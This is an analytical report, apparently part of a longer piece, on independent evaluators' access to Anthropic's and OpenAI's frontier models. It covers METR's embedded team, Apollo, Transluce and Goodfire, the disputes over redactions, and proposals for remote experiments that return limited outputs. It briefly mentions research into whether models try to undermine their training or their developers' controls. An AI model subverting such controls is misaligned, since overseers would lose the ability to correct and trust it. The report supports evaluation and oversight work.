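METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, was still working largely from outside in June 2026. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, and updated its answers to a risk questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

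In September, Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

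Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders who see the material can instead publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison only partly fits, because regulators send examiners whether or not the bank wants them, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

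*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is setting up for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. The top tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access, which only METR has.

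METR's next report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

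Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, whereas three weeks earlier it had announced only narrow categories for redaction. METR may have done the work under different terms. Readers are still better off than before, because they have an independent organisation's judgement and know roughly what is missing. But they cannot check the reasoning, and METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A policymaker may be able to use a conclusion without its evidence, but a scientist needs the evidence to repeat or extend the work.

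### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares their terms with those of METR's agreement with Anthropic, and "unclear" means the public accounts are vague on that point.

| Agreement | Outside staff | What they may examine | Length | Redactions and publication |
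|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR employees | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Unclear | METR publishes its assessments; Anthropic may redact narrow categories |
| OpenAI and METR | Unclear | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six Apollo employees | Whether models try to undermine their training or controls | Four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
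| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce employees whom OpenAI has approved | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | A public report; OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay secret |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Goodfire's interpretability researchers | Model internals during training | Unclear | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |

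The Apollo agreement centres on claims that evidence could disprove. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. To answer them, Apollo's staff will see relevant code, data and reinforcement learning records, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. They can also question versions of a model saved partway through training, which addresses Apollo's complaint about testing only finished models.

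OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo cannot publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. OpenAI has agreed not to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of access terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce's staff will read raw chains of thought and many records from earlier training and tests. They may ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI will decide whether to grant it, and Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and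 Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive an unredacted version of the report.

These arrangements give outsiders a good deal of information, but most of it is not the kind interpretability depends on. Transluce's terms cover written reasoning, transcripts, test results and use of some of its own tools, but do not mention activations. The list of what Apollo may see does not include them either. METR's access at Anthropic might extend to tools for reading activations, since the company's risk assessors may have them, but these would be awkward to use without knowing the model's architecture.

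Goodfire is the only outside group that is clearly there to study model internals. It is also the least independent, because it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and OpenAI recently discussed buying it. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That does not make the research worse, and Goodfire may well find faults that OpenAI can fix. But outsiders who want an independent view of what happens inside an OpenAI model will have to rely on a company with a commercial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

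### Altman's pledge

In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outside researchers find blind spots.

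Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and offers each different terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed. Mowshowitz added that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

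Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate, given what Altman had promised.

Some of these critics have a quarrel with OpenAI, including the fired researchers and the parent organisation of Mother Jones, which is suing the company over copyright. But the central charge does not depend on their word, because Transluce, which accepted OpenAI's terms, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

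OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company also says that assessors will use some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code and training data. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies accepted independent assessment. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the four agreements satisfy the accord. He is more troubled that OpenAI mentioned the accord but left out Altman's stronger pledge.

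OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised, but it has come much closer since June, when its lawyers had to approve METR's post. Transluce now has editorial control over its report, and Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks, with access to more models and to information on how test results influence releases. If its terms are no broader than those of the first assessment, it will be hard to keep calling the current agreements a first step.

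Anthropic has come closer to giving reviewers employee-like access, but Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Both companies also choose who reviews them.

### Assessment and open-ended science

An assessor starts from a question about risk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This suits an audit, because everyone knows beforehand what a failure would look like. But a researcher who wants to know how Claude plans a rhyme has no safety claim to test, and so no obvious place in such a programme. An assessor with six weeks and an agreed scope would also have little time to pursue a surprising result.

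Unrestricted access matters for interpretability because many of the field's findings were surprises. Nanda and his colleagues were checking Anthropic's results when they noticed Chinese tokens in Qwen that stood for whole questions. They could follow this up because they had the model and nobody had limited what they could look at.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a university among its outside assessors. It is unclear whether any university group has white-box access to a closed frontier model through a private arrangement or a joint project. Bucknall and Trager's figures suggest that joint projects have been the most likely route. Only 1 of the 18 academic papers in their collection studied a model that the researchers or their organisation had built, compared with 26 of 37 company papers and 4 of 10 papers that academics and companies wrote together. These numbers are small, date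 from early 2023 and cover all of AI safety, not just interpretability. A joint paper also doesn't show how much access the academics themselves had. Joint projects give the company a share in deciding what the paper says, which independent access is supposed to prevent.

Government institutes have official standing and no product to sell, but their access to closed models can still shrink quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute has long-standing arrangements to test models from the main developers before release, and it tested GPT-6 Astra. However, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September, the first time the company had left the institute out. The institute's director told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model when it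 came out.

Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both companies not to share their newest models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A company may therefore be unable to give foreign researchers access even if it wants to. The reported access is for testing before release, which can be done without examining activations, so it should not be counted as white-box access without further evidence.

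### What holds the companies back

Trade secrets caused much of the trouble in the autumn negotiations. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, an assessor investigating why a model deceives people may need details of its training that would also be useful to the company's competitors.

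Bucknall and Trager note that if a company reveals even the size of a model, others may set out to build one at least as large. They also say a competitor can cheaply copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its replies. Ordinary customers already pose this second risk because they receive those replies, so a few vetted researchers running experiments on activations would add little to it.

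Theft of the weights would be far worse, since a thief could then run the whole model. Companies can reduce the danger by having outsiders work in their offices on company computers, as Anthropic does with METR and OpenAI plans to do with Transluce. Neither group needs its own copy of a model. But only a few people can work this way, and they have to be able to spend weeks or months on site.

Outside investigators and the companies they examine are both short of time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and had six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than people. Even METR's six-person team at Anthropic may be too small. In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people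 cannot audit a frontier AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His firm sells security services, but his point about the volume of documents is plausible.

When outsiders work inside a company, its employees have to answer their questions, arrange access and check their reports for secrets. Giving 100 university groups one day of help a week each would take 20 full-time employees, slightly more than the 18 people on Anthropic's interpretability team in June 2024. This arrangement may work for a few assessors, but it is a poor way to give a whole research field access to a model.

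### Experiments that return limited outputs

Remote experiments would take less staff time and carry less risk of theft. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal from OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, in which outsiders write their code using mock parts of an AI system and mock data. The company then runs the finished code on the real system. They also cite "federated evaluations", which let outsiders test a model while limiting what they can see directly. NDIF already does something close to this with open-weight models.

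For example, a researcher testing whether an AI system used an applicant's sex to reject a loan could develop her experiment on Llama and send the code to the system's developer. The developer would check the code, run it on 1,000 applications, and report how accurately her probe detects each applicant's sex. It would also report two decisions for each application, one with the system's activations unaltered and one with the applicant's sex changed in them.

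Those 2,000 decisions are yes-or-no answers, so together they take up 250 bytes. The raw activations for one token per application at one layer would take up about 33 megabytes, assuming 16,384 numbers per token at two bytes each. The small output also makes theft impractical. Even if the researcher found a way to hide stolen weights in her answers, she would need 8 billion such experiments to copy a two-terabyte model.

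Limiting the size of the output does much less to protect small secrets. The number of layers fits in a single byte, and a researcher who patches every layer learns it by counting the results. The company could report positions as fractions of the model's depth, such as "about halfway through", which would be enough for the loan question but not for tracing how two attention heads in particular layers work together. Bucknall and Trager suggest that companies share sensitive details only with the most trusted researchers, who would have to keep them confidential, and admit that this could restrict what those researchers publish.

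Remote experiments also make exploration harder. The unexpected features in a sparse autoencoder are useful only if someone looks at them. A company could train an autoencoder on its own computers and show outsiders the text that activates each feature, while hiding the directions in the activations. That would be much more useful than a table of scores, but it would cost more to run, and someone would have to check that the examples contained no customer data.

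Someone must also decide which experiments to accept. Bucknall and Trager propose an independent board that would weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each project, so that the company's own researchers need not decide. Alternatively, an independent organisation could act as an intermediary between several companies and the researchers. It could set common terms, which would address the complaint that OpenAI gives each assessor a different deal. Bucknall and Trager warn that such an organisation might break competition law, make it harder for newcomers to enter AI research or give the leading companies even more power.

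Interpretability would be a good subject for a first trial, because researchers can already develop their code on open-weight models with standard tools. A company could begin with a short list of experiments chosen by an outside panel, such as tests of the 30 findings that would show whether results from open models hold in closed ones. At OpenAI, Goodfire's researchers already have the software and access to run these experiments. They would need OpenAI's permission and an advance agreement to publish failures as well as successes.
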